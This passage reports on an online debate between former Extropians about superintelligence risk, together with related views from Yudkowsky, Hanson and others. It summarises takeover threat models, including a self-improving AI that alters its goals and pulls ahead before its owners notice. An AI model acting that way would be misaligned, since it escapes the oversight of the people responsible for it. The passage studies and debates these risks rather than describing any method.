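On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky, Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and writer on transhumanism, debated AI online. All four had been regulars on the old Extropians list. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), by another veteran of the movement who sides with the optimists, describes the discussion.

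Yudkowsky, who had once wanted to build a seed AI as soon as possible, now wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Nate Soares, he argued that nobody can inspect a language model well enough to know what it does or why, so a superintelligence made by such methods would kill everyone, even if it hated no one. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be prepared to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He had already complained in 2008 about people who build minds they don't understand, but he mostly doubted then that such methods would work, and he now fears them because they do.

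"We're all good people," Vita-More told the other participants. "We're not aligned." More emphasised the danger of going without advanced AI, since everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might help prevent it. Others wanted several imperfect layers of protection instead of one perfect guarantee, or hoped that people would keep up by enhancing their own brains. Some also expected language models to be only a tool for building a different kind of AI that reasons openly, like a scientist, and that people can inspect. In that case, learned systems would build something closer to what the designers of Cyc had wanted.

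Hanson, who was not among the four, repeated in posts in 2023 that the foom scenario requires too many unlikely things to happen together. One system would have to find an extraordinary way to improve itself, pull far ahead of every rival, and change its goals drastically, all before its owners noticed and reacted. As a precaution, he proposed making AI developers legally liable for such a disaster and requiring them to carry insurance, much as he had suggested in 2008.

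The LessWrong scorer put Hanson's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at under 1 percent and Yudkowsky's at over 99 percent. But a commenter recalled that Hanson had also given about a 30 percent chance of human extinction within a year of human-level AI. Hanson's two figures may differ because of what he counts as a catastrophe. He regards advanced AIs as a kind of descendant and does not think a future in which they eventually replace humans is necessarily bad, whereas Yudkowsky considers most such futures catastrophic.
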